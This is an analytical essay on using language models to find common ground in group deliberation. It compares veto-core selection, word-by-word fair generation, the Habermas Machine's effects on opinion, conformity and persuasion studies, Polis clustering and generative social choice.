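The critical epsilon of a statement is the smallest ε at which no coalition can block it, so a lower value means better common ground, and zero is ideal. In the example with ten members, the three opponents of statement A can block it as long as 0.9 > 0.7 + ε, that is, until ε reaches 0.2. No other coalition can block A at that value either, so A's critical epsilon is 0.2, while B's is zero.

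The margin is necessary because the core can be empty at ε = 0 when there are infinitely many possible statements. If every draft has an alternative that all the members like slightly better, the whole group can block every draft, since a unanimous group needs only a share greater than zero.

With any positive margin, some draft always survives. A finite list shows why. Suppose ten members take turns striking out the draft they like least from a list of eleven. One draft remains, and no coalition can block it. Suppose any three members all prefer some set of drafts to the survivor. Each of them struck out their least favorite draft while the survivor was still on the list, so the set can't include those three drafts or the survivor. It therefore contains at most seven of the eleven drafts, or 64%, but three members out of ten need more than 70% to block the survivor. The same argument works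 for a coalition of any size.

When there are infinitely many possible drafts, Chooi and colleagues let each of the *n* members in turn strike out drafts that hold a share (1 − ε)/*n* of the probability. The drafts left at the end hold a share ε, and all of them are in the core.

### Finding a statement nobody can block

The practical method is very simple:

1. Ask the model for a batch of drafts.
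2. Pick a member at random and ask which remaining draft they like least.
3. Delete that draft, and repeat step 2 until one is left.

Chooi and colleagues prove that if the batch is large enough, the last draft is very likely to be in the ε-core for the whole population and for everything the model might have written. The required batch size grows in proportion to 1/ε², apart from a logarithmic factor, and doesn't depend on the size of the population.

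The constants are large, though. For a margin of 0.1 and a 95% chance of success, the formula gives a batch of about 10,800 drafts and almost as many questions. In a group of five, each member would have to answer more than 2,000 questions. A model that predicts people's preferences could answer for them, as in the Habermas Machine's simulated elections, but then the guarantee would apply to the predicted preferences. If the model predicted a member's preferences wrongly, that member would get a veto over the wrong drafts.

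It takes far fewer drafts to produce a good statement than to identify one. About 30 drafts have a 95% chance of including at least one with a critical epsilon of 0.1 or less. But Chooi and colleagues prove that no method can always identify such a statement with fewer than about 1/ε² drafts or questions. For the drafts, their proof uses a population split evenly between two statements. The right choice then depends on which statement the model writes slightly more often, and finding that out is like telling a slightly biased coin from a fair one. A similar argument covers the questions, using a model that is equally likely to write either statement and a population that is split slightly unevenly.

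By the same calculation, the Habermas Machine's 16 drafts have a 95% chance of including a statement with a critical epsilon of about 0.19 or less. That is hardly better than statement A, which three members out of ten ranked last. But this is a worst-case bound, and most groups are probably easier to satisfy.

### How do the rules compare in simulations?

Chooi and colleagues tested the rules on simulated Americans, with GPT-5 mini playing fictional people from detailed profiles. For each of six political topics, 100 voters each wrote a statement and ranked all 100 statements. The researchers gave the voting rules only 20 of the voters and 20 of the statements, then calculated the winner's critical epsilon for the full 100. They repeated this 40 times for most topics.

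In place of random turns, they used a method called veto by consumption. All the voters "eat" their least favourite statements at the same speed, and move on to the next whenever one is finished. It always picks from the core of the voters and statements it is given, and it treats all voters alike. This table gives the average critical epsilon for the three most divisive topics:

| How the statement was chosen | Abortion | Electoral College | Healthcare |
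|---|---|---|---|
| Veto by consumption | 0.0008 | 0.0000 | 0.0003 |
| Borda count | 0.0075 | 0.0023 | 0.0005 |
| Schulze method | 0.0108 | 0.0040 | 0.0030 |
| Plurality (most first choices) | 0.0865 | 0.0460 | 0.0158 |
| Random choice | 0.0609 | 0.0108 | 0.0082 |
| GPT writes a new one from the 20 statements | 0.0055 | 0.0108 | 0.0090 |
| GPT also sees the 20 voters' rankings | 0.0030 | 0.0053 | 0.0038 |

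Plurality did worse than picking a statement at random, presumably because a statement can have the most first choices while many other voters hate it. The Schulze method's averages are at least ten times the veto method's, but still small. On abortion, the Schulze winner had a critical epsilon below 0.01 in 75% of the runs.

In these simulations, the Schulze method usually found common ground but occasionally failed badly. In the worst 1% of runs on abortion, its critical epsilon was about 0.14 or more, compared with 0.016 for the veto method. These worst runs support the case for a guarantee better than the averages do. The Borda count did equally badly in its worst runs on that topic, so the weakness isn't specific to the Schulze method.

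The veto method's lead is also unsurprising, since the researchers measured the property it is designed to have. They had asked each simulated voter for a "bridging" statement that aims for common ground, which probably removed many of the divisive drafts that would have shown clearer differences between the rules. The Habermas Machine's drafts are meant to unite people too, so the small differences may be realistic.

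Chooi and colleagues also applied the rules to rankings by real voters, including those from the Habermas Machine experiments. The rules came out in the same order, with the Borda count the best of the standard rules and plurality the worst. However, the Borda count is the points system that people can manipulate by adding copies of a statement, so it lacks the protection that led Tessler and colleagues to choose the Schulze method.

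### Can a language model simply write the common ground?

On the mixed population, GPT's own statements did fairly well. When GPT also saw the voters' rankings, its average was better than the Schulze method's on two of the six topics, abortion and policing, and worse on the other four. The results changed when Chooi and colleagues used only conservative or only progressive voters. These are the averages for abortion:

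| Method | Mixed | Conservative | Progressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veto by consumption | 0.0008 | 0.0013 | 0.0000 |
| GPT sees only the topic | 0.0103 | 0.2775 | 0.0185 |
| GPT sees 20 statements | 0.0055 | 0.2313 | 0.0095 |
| GPT sees the topic and 20 voters' profiles | 0.0030 | 0.1065 | 0.0058 |

For conservatives, the statement GPT wrote from their 20 statements was worse than a random choice (0.1751). The researchers had predicted trouble with any skewed population because developers train these models to suit the general public, but GPT did well with the progressive group, which was just as skewed. More likely, the middle position GPT writes on abortion is closer to what the progressive voters wanted. The gap was smaller or absent on other topics.

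This is a good reason to use an explicit voting rule, even if a current model writes excellent drafts. A model that leans one way can still write a few drafts that suit the group, and a vote can select them. Asking the model to choose is less reliable. When GPT picked one of the 20 statements on abortion, its choices averaged 0.0038 when it had only the text and 0.0143 when it also had the voters' rankings.

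### Who decides what the model is likely to write?

The most serious problem with the guarantee is that it depends on how often the model writes each kind of draft. In the example with ten members, the three opponents can block A because the model writes it only 10% of the time. If the model wrote A 30% of the time, they would prefer only 70% of the drafts to it and could no longer block it, even though nobody's ranking had changed. Whoever trains or prompts the model can therefore change which statements count as common ground.

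The definition can also block a popular draft. Suppose the model writes 99 drafts that keep the present policy and one that contains a clever new compromise. Ninety per cent of the group prefer the compromise. The other 10% prefer the 99 ordinary drafts, and since 99% is more than 90%, they can block the compromise. The Schulze method would choose it. Chooi and colleagues take the rarity of the insulting draft as a sign that it is a fringe view, but a draft may also be rare because the model rarely produces new ideas, and the definition does not distinguish between the two cases.

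Chooi and colleagues accept that the mix of drafts must be broadly acceptable to the voters. They argue that some such weighting is unavoidable, because a rule that treats all options alike in effect gives them equal weight. With infinitely many options, equal weighting can be absurd. Suppose the options are all the numbers from 0 to 1, 99 voters like only 0, and one likes only 1. Equal weighting gives no weight to 0 or 1, the only numbers anyone wants.

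They suggest several better sources for the mix. One is a model before its final training, since such models seem to be more politically moderate. Another is a model fine-tuned for the purpose. A third, which they used in their experiments, is a model writing from the perspective of a randomly chosen voter.

The voter-based mix is appealing because it gives each person an equal share, but it can remove most of the minority's protection if people simply write what they want. Suppose seven members write drafts that keep the speed limits, three write drafts that lower them, and everyone prefers all the drafts on their own side. The seven can block each of the other side's three drafts, because they prefer 70% of the drafts to it and a group of seven needs to prefer only more than 30%. The three can block at most the two drafts they like least, and only if they agree on which those are. The winning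 draft therefore keeps the speed limits, as it would under majority rule, though its wording may be less objectionable. The veto core can contain a compromise only if somebody has drafted one, so the instruction to write bridging statements was an important part of the experiment.

Chooi and colleagues also consider weighting each statement by how much the voters value it, with every voter's values adding up to the same total. A minority would then need to be larger to block a statement that people value highly, which would protect the clever compromise. But the system would have to know how strongly people feel, and rankings were attractive partly because they don't require that.

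### Building fairness into each word

All these rules select from finished drafts. Blair and Larson argue that this gives the model too much influence, because its biases have already shaped the drafts. Their October 2025 method applies a fairness rule while the model is writing the text.

They treat writing as a simple case of a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical description of step-by-step choice. The state is the text so far, and each action adds the next token, which is a word or part of a word. The process ends when the model picks a special end marker.

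A language model prompted with a member's opinion stands in for that member. At each step, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the logarithm of that probability is the member's reward. If πᵢ(s, a) is the probability that member *i*'s model gives to token *a* after text *s*, the member's total for a statement X is

Uᵢ(X) = log πᵢ(s₀, a₁) + log πᵢ(s₁, a₂) + … ,

with one term for each token (the full definition also has a scaling factor). The egalitarian objective is to find the statement with the highest minimum of these totals, which is the extreme setting of the welfare formula from the 2022 model.

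Choosing one word at a time can lead to hedging, as Blair and Larson recognise. Suppose two members' models are continuing "The speed limit should be". One gives "lower" a probability of 0.6 and the other gives it 0.02, while both give "reviewed" 0.1. The minimum is higher for "reviewed", so a search that looks only one word ahead picks that evasive option. But the models might give "lower near schools" probabilities of 0.16 and 0.016, and both might give "reviewed by local councils" 0.003. A search that looks several words ahead would choose "lower near schools", which has the higher minimum because the qualification makes it acceptable to both members.

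Blair and Larson tried two search methods. Finite lookahead examines continuations of up to four tokens, adds the first token of the best one, and repeats the process. Beam search keeps the four most promising partial texts at every step. Neither is certain to find the best statement.

### A fair lottery over statements

Blair and Larson have no fairness guarantee for a single statement. What they can prove concerns a lottery, in which the system draws one statement at random with fixed probabilities. Here a member's utility Uᵢ(p) is the average probability that their model gives to the statement drawn from lottery *p*. The lottery is in the ex-ante core if there is no coalition S and no other lottery *p′* such that

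(|S|/n) × Uᵢ(p′) ≥ Uᵢ(p)

for every member of S, with at least one of them strictly better off. In other words, no coalition could do better by taking its proportional share of the probability and spending it as it likes. "Ex ante" means that the test applies before the draw.

Suppose seven members value only statement A and three value only statement B, each at 1. A system that always chooses A gives the three nothing. They have a valid objection, because with their 30% share they could get B 30% of the time. The lottery that maximises the product of everyone's utilities chooses A 70% of the time and B 30%, so each group gets exactly what its share allows. Blair and Larson use the fact that maximising this product always gives a lottery in the core, and show how to turn that lottery into probabilities for each next token.

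The draw shares out chances fairly, but it is an odd way to find common ground. It leaves either seven members or three with a statement they don't value at all. If there were a third statement that everybody could tolerate, the veto core would be more useful, because it protects members from ending up with a statement they can't tolerate.

The method is also hard to use in practice because it needs a probability for every possible statement. With only two choices for each token, a statement of 50 tokens has about a million billion possible versions. Blair and Larson suggest choosing blocks of several tokens from a limited set. The guarantee then covers only the statements that remain, and Blair and Larson prove that the loss can be arbitrarily large, since the limited set may leave out the one statement everybody likes. They tested the lottery on invented preferences over a tree of 81 tiny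 texts.

### Does word-by-word writing beat the Habermas Machine?

In the main comparison, beam search averaged 2.87, much better than both versions of the Habermas Machine, and finite lookahead averaged 4.18. A lower score means the statement better fits the member it suits least.

These results look much less impressive in Blair and Larson's additional tests. They had another model, Gemma 2, write statements on five questions. Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 then scored the results, and GPT-4.1 ranked the methods on behalf of each member. The last column gives the average of the worst rank that any member gave, where 1 is best and 6 is worst:

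| Method | Score from Gemma | Score from Llama | Worst rank from GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 50 finished drafts | 7.43 | 7.58 | 3.33 |
| Beam search | 7.84 | 10.16 | 5.07 |
| Finite lookahead | 8.01 | 8.49 | 5.80 |
| Best of 5 finished drafts | 9.75 | 7.67 | 5.33 |
| Prompted Habermas Machine, 5 drafts | 17.11 | 12.48 | 5.40 |

Choosing the best of 50 finished drafts beat both searches on every measure. In the main comparison, that method had only four drafts to choose from, so its poor result there may have come from having too few drafts rather than from choosing among finished ones. Beam search's lead over the Habermas Machine also shrank considerably when a model other than the one that wrote the statements did the scoring, and GPT-4.1 rated the two about equally.

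The statements themselves are a better reason for doubt. One question asked whether we are living in a golden age of democracy. Two of the five participants said yes, two said no, and one thought most Western countries were doing comparatively well. Beam search produced a statement that begins by denying that this is a golden age. Yet it had by far the best average score, 3.22 (lower is better). Choosing the best of four drafts produced a statement that accommodated both sides, but it averaged 8.57. Apparently, a plain, predictable sentence can score well even with participants it contradicts.

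The original Habermas Machine has a different problem, in that some of its statements mostly repeat one participant's opinion. Its statement on whether it is acceptable to eat animals copies one opinion almost word for word, and most of its statement on Britain's ties to Europe also comes from one participant. The 2022 model had already done the same on house prices. Three examples are too few to show how common the problem is, but they show that it continued in the later system.

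### What has nobody tested with real groups?

Neither Chooi and colleagues nor Blair and Larson have asked a group that deliberated to judge the statement their method produced. The real rankings in the veto study came from people voting under other rules. The token-level study used real opinions, but only language models judged the finished statements.

A fairly inexpensive experiment would compare three statements for each group. The Schulze winner and the last draft left after vetoes would come from the same batch of drafts, and a word-by-word search would produce the third statement. Members would then rate how strongly they endorse each statement without knowing its source. The lowest rating in each group would matter most, since the veto and search methods are both meant to protect the least satisfied members. The experiment would need many divided groups, because the methods will often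 choose similar statements when people already agree.

In some groups, it should also let members cast the vetoes themselves. People who know that their last place counts as a veto may use it against a popular rival rather than the draft they find worst. Ianovski and Kondratev show that a voter who expects the worst of the surviving options to win can efficiently work out how to manipulate the core. We don't know whether members of a small group would bother. Work on the veto core has since moved on to sets of statements, as in *Veto Proportionality in Multiwinner Voting with Ranked Preferences* (2026), but comparing the veto core with the Schulze method for a single statement still requires human judges.

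## Does the process change what people think?

A person can endorse a consensus statement without changing their mind, perhaps because it seems a fair compromise. To see whether opinions changed, Tessler and colleagues had participants rate the position statements at the start of the session and again at the end, about an hour later. From these ratings they calculated a group agreement index, the gap in percentage points between the share of a group that agrees with a position statement and the share that disagrees. If 80% agree that taxes are too high and 20% disagree, the index is 60. The index ranges from 0 for an even split to 100 for a unanimous group.

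After mediated deliberation, the index rose by about eight points on average. It did not rise among people who only read and rated one another's opinions:

| Participants | Change in index | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| First main cohort | +8.6 | 4.9 to 12.3 |
| Second main cohort | +9.3 | 6.4 to 12.2 |
| Third main cohort | +5.9 | 2.2 to 9.6 |
| Opinions only, no group statement | −0.5 | −2.6 to 1.6 |

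The average change of eight points is modest. In a group of five with no neutral members, one person switching from the smaller side to the larger adds 40 points, so eight points is equivalent to one such switch in every five discussions. In the first cohort, the share of groups in which everyone took the same side rose from 22.8% to 38.6%, with similar rises in the other two cohorts.

The index counts how many members are on each side and ignores how far apart their ratings are, so it can miss large shifts and exaggerate small ones. Suppose three members rate a position statement 7 and two rate it 1. If the three drop to 5 and the two rise to 3, the group is much closer together, but the index stays at 20. If the ratings start at 5, 5, 5, 3 and 3, and one of the 3s becomes a 5, the index rises to 60.

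Participants also described their own shifts after each round. In 30.1% of rounds they said their view had moved closer to the group's, in 60.3% they reported no change, and in 4.6% they said it had moved in some other way. Yet in 66.6% of rounds they chose the final group statement over their own original opinion as the best expression of what they now thought. The 60.3% and 66.6% must overlap, so in at least 27% of rounds a participant reported no change but still preferred the group's statement. That is not very surprising, since the machine's statements were longer than most opinions and probably better written than a paragraph typed in five minutes. The 30.1% figure is a better guide to how often people thought they had changed their minds.

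### Why didn't reading the opinions have the same effect?

People learn other members' views by reading a group statement, and that alone might cause the shift. To test this, Tessler and colleagues recruited another 372 people in 75 groups, who rated each other's opinions instead of group statements. Agreement in these groups did not change, a statistically significant difference from the main cohorts (p = 0.006).

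People give more moderate answers when they take the same survey twice, but this can't explain the result of the DeepMind experiment. *Beyond Polarization* (Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues, 2026) found the effect in two large online deliberative polls, where members of the public discuss policy in small groups and question experts. Opinions converged even in the control groups, which only answered the survey twice. In the DeepMind experiment, the participants who only read opinions also rated the position statements twice, yet only the mediated groups' opinions moved.

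The result is hard to explain if good reasons changed people's minds, because the people who read the opinions saw the reasons in full, whereas the mediated groups saw only what the machine had kept. Perhaps people discount an argument when it supports a conclusion they reject, and take it more seriously in a text that also includes their own concerns. That would be an advantage of mediation, but the experiment doesn't test it directly. The groups that read opinions also skipped the critique stage, so they had less occasion to reconsider their views.

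Critiques are probably not essential, though. The experiment with human mediators had no critique stage either, and an exploratory analysis found similar convergence in the rounds where the human's statement beat the machine's. According to the *Habermas Machine* explainer, the human mediators raised group agreement about as much as the machine did. This suggests that the effect comes from mediation in general rather than from anything specific to the machine. The evidence is weak, however, because members had read both statements, so the machine's text may have contributed even when the human's statement won.

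Participants in the DeepMind control also read paragraphs instead of talking to each other. Tessler and colleagues make this sound like a conversation when they write in their summary of the study that convergence did not occur when participants "directly exchanged views, unmediated". Live discussion can bring people together without a mediator's text. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026) compared three ways of preparing for a group discussion, and the discussion narrowed the range of opinions in all of them, most of all among people who had first reflected on the issue with an AI system. The DeepMind control therefore shows that mediation does more than silent reading, but it does not show whether mediation does more than an ordinary discussion.

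### Did people follow the majority?

Views moved towards the majority more often than away from it. The initial majority grew in 29–32% of rounds, depending on the cohort, and the minority grew in 20–26%. If people had switched sides at random, the majority would have tended to shrink, because it had more members who could switch. So the drift towards the majority was probably not due to chance. It happened even though the revised statements gave minority opinions slightly more than their proportional weight.

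People may change their views to conform. In their 2026 paper, Tessler and colleagues argue that private mediation protects participants from the pressure to say what others want to hear, because they never face each other. That is a good reason to doubt that they were saving face. But a statement that opens with "we believe" still presents a view as the group's, and readers may defer to it even in private.

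*A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (Venerina, Koch and colleagues, 2026) compared these two kinds of influence. The study gave 165 people in Russia moral dilemmas, such as whether to sacrifice one life to save several. Some participants answered on a video call with six actors, who all gave the same answer against the usual moral norm. Others heard a synthetic voice that they believed was an AI system, which gave an answer either alone or with a sentence or two of justification. Another group answered with no outside influence.

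The AI's bare answers had the least effect, while its answers with reasons moved people about as much as the human majority did. In the group with actors, 56% of spoken answers differed from what participants wrote privately on a form, compared with 2.6% in the group with the AI that gave reasons. This suggests that people often pretend to agree with a human majority but accept a machine's reasoned answer. The study needs replication, partly because it describes its conformity score confusingly. It uses the control group's answers as the baseline but counts closeness to that baseline as conformity.

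Another difference is that Venerina and colleagues scripted the voice to contradict people's moral views, whereas the Habermas Machine builds its statement from the participants' own opinions. Still, the experiment suggests that private ratings rule out only the conformity people perform for an audience.

Groups can also converge on something their members don't much like. In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026), groups of 24 described an abstract shape over 40 rounds. In each round, participants worked in random pairs and received a score for how similar their descriptions were. Groups that were 75% AI agents converged at least as strongly as all-human groups, but their human members agreed less with the final description than people in groups with only a few agents.

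This game used abstract shapes, about which people have no political convictions, and rewarded matching for its own sake. In the DeepMind study, the more a participant endorsed the final statement, the more closely their later rating reflected the other members' initial views. Tessler and colleagues take this as a sign that a good statement lets people shift their views, but it could equally be that people whose views had already shifted liked the statement more.

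### Can we tell conformity from reconsideration?

Goyal and colleagues propose looking at whether people change places. If everyone moves halfway towards the average, disagreement falls but the order stays the same, and whoever was most in favour is still most in favour. If people reconsider the issue, some should overtake others. The researchers measure this with Kendall's rank correlation, τ (tau). Ignoring ties, it is

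τ = (C − D) / (C + D),

where C is the number of pairs of people who are in the same order before and after, and D is the number of pairs whose order has reversed. Five people form ten pairs. If three pairs reverse, τ is (7 − 3) / 10, or 0.4, and if none do, it is 1.

In the two deliberative polls, τ was lower among people who had deliberated than among the controls on 97% of the questions in one poll and 93% in the other. Disagreement rose on some questions and fell on others. With the Habermas Machine, agreement rose fairly steadily. The results differ perhaps because the groups in the polls drafted questions for experts and did not have to find a common position.

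A low τ doesn't rule out conformity, though, because people were in different groups. One person might rate a proposal 4 in a group that averages 8, while another rates it 6 in a group that averages 2. If each drifts towards their own group, they may end at 7 and 3, reversing their order even though both only conformed. To distinguish conformity from other changes of opinion, researchers would need to compare people within the same group, or at least account for each group's initial opinions.

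A third event gives better evidence that reasons matter in live discussion. Goyal and colleagues used a language model to code 6,232 statements from 116 group discussions. Groups moved further towards a proposal when speakers expressed more support for it, and this relationship was stronger when speakers justified their positions. New information made no comparable difference. The data are observational, so the researchers can't show that the justifications caused the shifts. But if reasons do persuade people, a mediator that compresses five opinions into 125 words should keep the reasons behind those opinions.

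### What happened in the virtual citizens' assembly?

The main cohorts discussed many different questions, so it is hard to tell whether separate groups moved in the same direction. In the virtual citizens' assembly, Tessler and colleagues had every group discuss the same nine questions. The Sortition Foundation, a non-profit organisation that runs citizens' assemblies, recruited the 200 members by a lottery designed to mirror the UK population. They met online for an hour a week over three weeks in April and May 2023 and discussed three questions each time.

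The group agreement index rose in the assembly too. An exploratory analysis also found some evidence of a common shift on five of the nine questions:

| Position | Agreed before | Agreed after | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reduce the number of people in prison | 60% | 75% | below 0.001 |
| Make it easier for asylum seekers to enter the UK | 39% | 51% | below 0.001 |
| Encourage national pride | 42% | 57% | below 0.05 |
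| Raise the minimum wage | 77% | 85% | below 0.05 |
| Reach net zero emissions | 75% | 80% | below 0.05 |

Views on Brexit did not change at all. Opposition to free childcare from birth rose from 33% to 41%, but the change in ratings was not significant. With nine questions, one or two of the weaker results could easily be luck, but the shifts on prisons and asylum are much less likely to be luck.

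Drift towards the majority can explain some of this pattern. If each group moves towards its own majority, the whole assembly should lean further the way it already leaned, as it did on prisons, the minimum wage and net zero. This drift doesn't explain the results on asylum and national pride well, because support started below half, unless many people were neutral. Either the arguments on the initially less popular side were more convincing on those two issues, or something in the process favoured that side.

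Unlike members of an ordinary citizens' assembly, the participants didn't hear from experts, so the 12-point shift on asylum can't be explained by experts teaching them how the system works. They had only each other's opinions, as the machine presented them, and Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that ill-informed opinions can produce an ill-informed statement. We therefore can't infer from the shifts what the public would think if it were better informed.

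### Could the model have pushed people?

A language model may favour certain policies because of its training, and its statements could then move every group's opinions in the same direction. Four of the five shifts in the assembly were towards positions that people in Britain usually associate with the left. The exception was the shift on national pride.

Tessler and colleagues ran two tests for this kind of influence. Both used the position axis, which scores how close a text is to "yes" or "no". For the main cohorts, they calculated the share of statements each group saw that fell on the majority's side of the median opinion, and checked whether a larger share predicted more movement towards the majority. For the assembly, they did the same with the "agree" side. Neither relationship was statistically significant:

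| Test | Estimated effect | Approximate 95% interval | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority-leaning statements, main cohorts | 0.058 | −0.08 to 0.20 | 0.37 |
| "Agree"-leaning statements, assembly | 0.11 | −0.03 to 0.25 | 0.15 |

The article's summary states that biases in the AI did not cause the assembly's shifts. This conclusion is too strong, because both estimates are positive and their intervals include effects about twice as large. The position axis is a noisy measure, and this kind of noise usually makes a relationship look weaker than it is. The axis also cannot detect bias in a statement that sits exactly in the middle but gives one side its best arguments and the other side its worst.

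A consistent bias would be especially hard to find this way. If the machine pushed all the groups towards "agree" on prisons, they would read similar statements. The test would then have almost nothing to compare within that question and would have to rely largely on differences between the nine questions.

The null result also doesn't support the researchers' inference that people changed their opinions because of what the statements said, rather than because they saw so many statements on one side. Failing to find an effect of exposure is not evidence for an effect of content. A more informative experiment would randomly assign groups to a neutral mediator or one with a deliberate lean, and test whether opinions followed the lean.

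### How much can fluent text persuade?

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides the best recent evidence on how far AI-written text can shift opinions. In four experiments with 6,923 people, AI systems and human persuaders tried to persuade participants in one-to-one text conversations. Three experiments were about British policy questions, and the fourth was about donations to charity.

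On policy issues, the AI systems moved people about 13 points on a 100-point scale, compared with a conversation unrelated to politics. That was 4.6 points more than elite debaters, even though the debaters had chosen the issues and researched them in advance. The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it wrote. Its replies averaged 294 words, compared with 54 for the debaters. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI's replies to human length and speed, it did no better than coached debaters. Conversations with more checkable claims were also more persuasive, and inaccurate claims were associated with about as much persuasion as accurate ones.

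People might shift because they have read a lot of competent prose that takes roughly the same position. A group statement of 125 words has little room for factual claims, but participants in the full procedure read four statements and then four revised ones on each question. If all eight were about that long, they read roughly 1,000 words, compared with about 350 from the restricted AI in a typical conversation. The restricted AI still moved people by nearly 10 points.

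The tasks differ in ways that should make mediation less persuasive. The persuading AI had a fixed position to argue for and could answer each objection. The Habermas Machine takes its position from the group, and most of its statements fall between the members' opinions. The persuasion results show that current models can change political opinions through text. This makes it reasonable to suspect persuasion in the DeepMind experiments, but doesn't show that it happened. The suspicion would be stronger if a 2026 model replaced Chinchilla, because it might write more persuasively even without being told to.

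### How long do the shifts last?

Most of the effect of persuasion faded within months in one follow-up study. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again, and 2,782 people from the policy experiments gave new ratings 5 to 10 months after their conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95% interval 0.4 to 3.3). The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. The researchers did not preregister this follow-up, but the decline is large enough that its direction is hardly in doubt.

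In the Habermas Machine study, Tessler and colleagues collected the second ratings right after the session, and their article reports no later survey. The same people returned to the assembly a week later and could easily have rated the previous week's questions again. In their 2026 paper, Tessler and colleagues leave open whether people would keep accepting a proposal in the long run without the trust that face-to-face discussion builds.

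Changes of opinion after mediation might last longer than those after persuasion, since participants helped to shape the text and may feel that the conclusion is partly theirs. They might also fade just as quickly, in which case little would remain by the time a government acted on the result. A follow-up survey several months later would help to show which happens. Participants also knew that the purpose was to find common ground, and some may have overstated their agreement at the end out of politeness, which they would be less likely to do in the later survey.

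## What happens when the group is large or no single text will do?

The original experiments used groups of at most five people. A city or country might have thousands of participants, and parts of the procedure would stop working at that scale.

Reading time is one limit on large groups. Members of a Habermas Machine group read four statements at a time, and that number need not grow with the group. But if a thousand people wanted to choose among one another's 125-word drafts, each would need more than eight hours to read them at 250 words a minute, and nobody could rank them all. A language model can read the drafts instead, although rare views may then get almost no space in the resulting text.

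Unanimity also becomes nearly impossible. Suppose each person has a 10% chance of objecting to a proposal on speed limits, independently of the others. The chance that nobody objects is 59% in a group of five but less than one in 30,000 in a group of 100. A text that all 100 accept would therefore have to leave out almost every specific proposal. Organisers can ask for 80% support instead, but in a large group the other 20% may be thousands of people. Low and colleagues describe a similar tension on Habermolt, their website where AI agents deliberate for users. A statement that stays close to every agent's view tends to be general, and naming who should act and by when loses some agents' support.

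### How does Polis map opinion?

Polis (also written Pol.is) collects votes on many short statements rather than looking for a single text. Participants see one another's statements, of up to 140 characters, one at a time, and agree, disagree or pass. Governments in Taiwan, Finland and elsewhere have used it, and the AI company Anthropic used it to draft principles for a language model. In the largest conversation that *It Takes Three to Converse* (Gelauff, 2026) analysed, a German political movement asked more than 33,000 participants what it should stand for.

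The software turns each participant's votes into a point on a plane, so that people who vote alike are close together. It then divides the points into clusters. To find statements that appeal across the clusters, Polis calculates a score called group-aware consensus. For each cluster *g*, it estimates the probability of agreement as

p_g = (A_g + 1) / (S_g + 2),

where A_g is the number of people in the cluster who agreed with the statement and S_g is the number who voted on it. The added 1 and 2 keep the estimate near one half until enough people have voted. The score is the product of these estimates over all the clusters.

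Suppose one cluster contains 80% of the voters and the other 20%:

| Statement | Agreement in large cluster | Agreement in small cluster | Overall agreement | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.9 | 0.2 | 76% | 0.18 |
| Y | 0.6 | 0.6 | 60% | 0.36 |

X has more supporters, since 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.76. But Y has twice the group-aware score, because a low value in any cluster lowers the product. Multiplying gives the small cluster as much influence as the large one, so a statement can't score well on the majority's support alone.

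This protection depends on how the software divides people into clusters. Suppose one statement has agreement of 0.9 in one cluster and 0.45 in another, and a second statement has 0.65 in both. The second wins because its product is 0.42 and the first's is 0.41. If the software splits the first cluster into two that vote identically, the first statement wins by 0.36 to 0.27, even though no votes have changed.

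Gelauff's results suggest this could matter in practice. Polis starts each calculation from the previous result, so its clusters depend partly on the order in which votes arrived. When Gelauff recalculated the number of clusters from the final votes alone, it differed from the reported number in 42 of 112 conversations. Neither number is necessarily right. Polis also picks a number of clusters from two to five, so it will normally divide people into at least two groups even if there is no real division.

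Participants also don't see the whole range of opinion. The median participant voted on 15% of the available statements in conversations that kept adding new ones, and on 93% in conversations with few enough to finish. In both kinds, people typically spent about four minutes voting, and only about 8.5% came back for a second session, so most people who vote early never see what later participants write.

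The order of presentation can also work against unpopular views. When Polis chooses a statement to show, it normally gives 121 times as much weight to one that its first ten voters all accepted as to an otherwise equal one that its first ten voters all rejected. This saves participants' time, but a minority's statement may rarely reach its potential supporters if the first ten people to vote on it are opponents. The formula also favours statements that separate the clusters, which may partly offset this. A software bug switched the weighting off between March 2025 and July 2026.

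A more basic limit is that Polis can only pick out statements somebody has submitted. If nobody proposes lower speed limits near schools, the map can't show that both camps would accept them. Gelauff also cites a randomised trial by Venkat (2024), in which people in a nationally representative sample felt better represented by a summary based on social choice theory (the mathematical study of voting) than by the Polis summary.

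### How does a model write a representative slate?

*Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) combines voting theory with a language model that can write new statements. The method produces a slate, a small set of statements that each represent an equal share of the participants and may contradict each other.

The method needs answers to two kinds of query. If uᵢ(a) is how well statement *a* captures person *i*'s view, then

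- the discriminative query Disc(i, a) returns uᵢ(a), and
- the generative query Gen(S, r) returns the statement that makes the *r*-th highest value of uᵢ(a) among the people in S as large as possible.

With 100 people and *r* = 20, for example, the generative query looks for a statement that some 20 of them will like, judged by the least enthusiastic of the 20. With *r* = 100, it looks for the text that best suits the least satisfied person in the whole group. A slate of five for 100 people then takes three steps:

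1. Use the generative query to find the statement that best suits some 20 of the people who don't yet have one.
2. Use the discriminative query to find the 20 who like it most, and assign it to them.
3. Set those 20 aside and repeat until there are five statements.

Fish and colleagues prove that the slate has a property they call balanced justified representation. In plain terms, if a fifth of the participants could all be well served by some statement, at least one of them must already have a statement that serves them as well. Formally, take *n* people and a slate of *k* statements. There must be a way to assign each person a statement ω(i), with each statement going to about *n*/*k* people, so that no coalition T, statement *a* and threshold *t* satisfy all of these conditions:

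- T has at least *n*/*k* members;
- uᵢ(a) ≥ t for every member of T;
- uᵢ(ω(i)) < t for every member of T.

Suppose such a coalition existed. At the start of the round in which the first of its members received a statement, the whole coalition was still waiting, so the generative query could have returned *a*, which would have given 20 people at least *t*. The statement it returned was at least as good for the 20 people it served. The coalition's first member was one of them and so received at least *t*, which contradicts the third condition.

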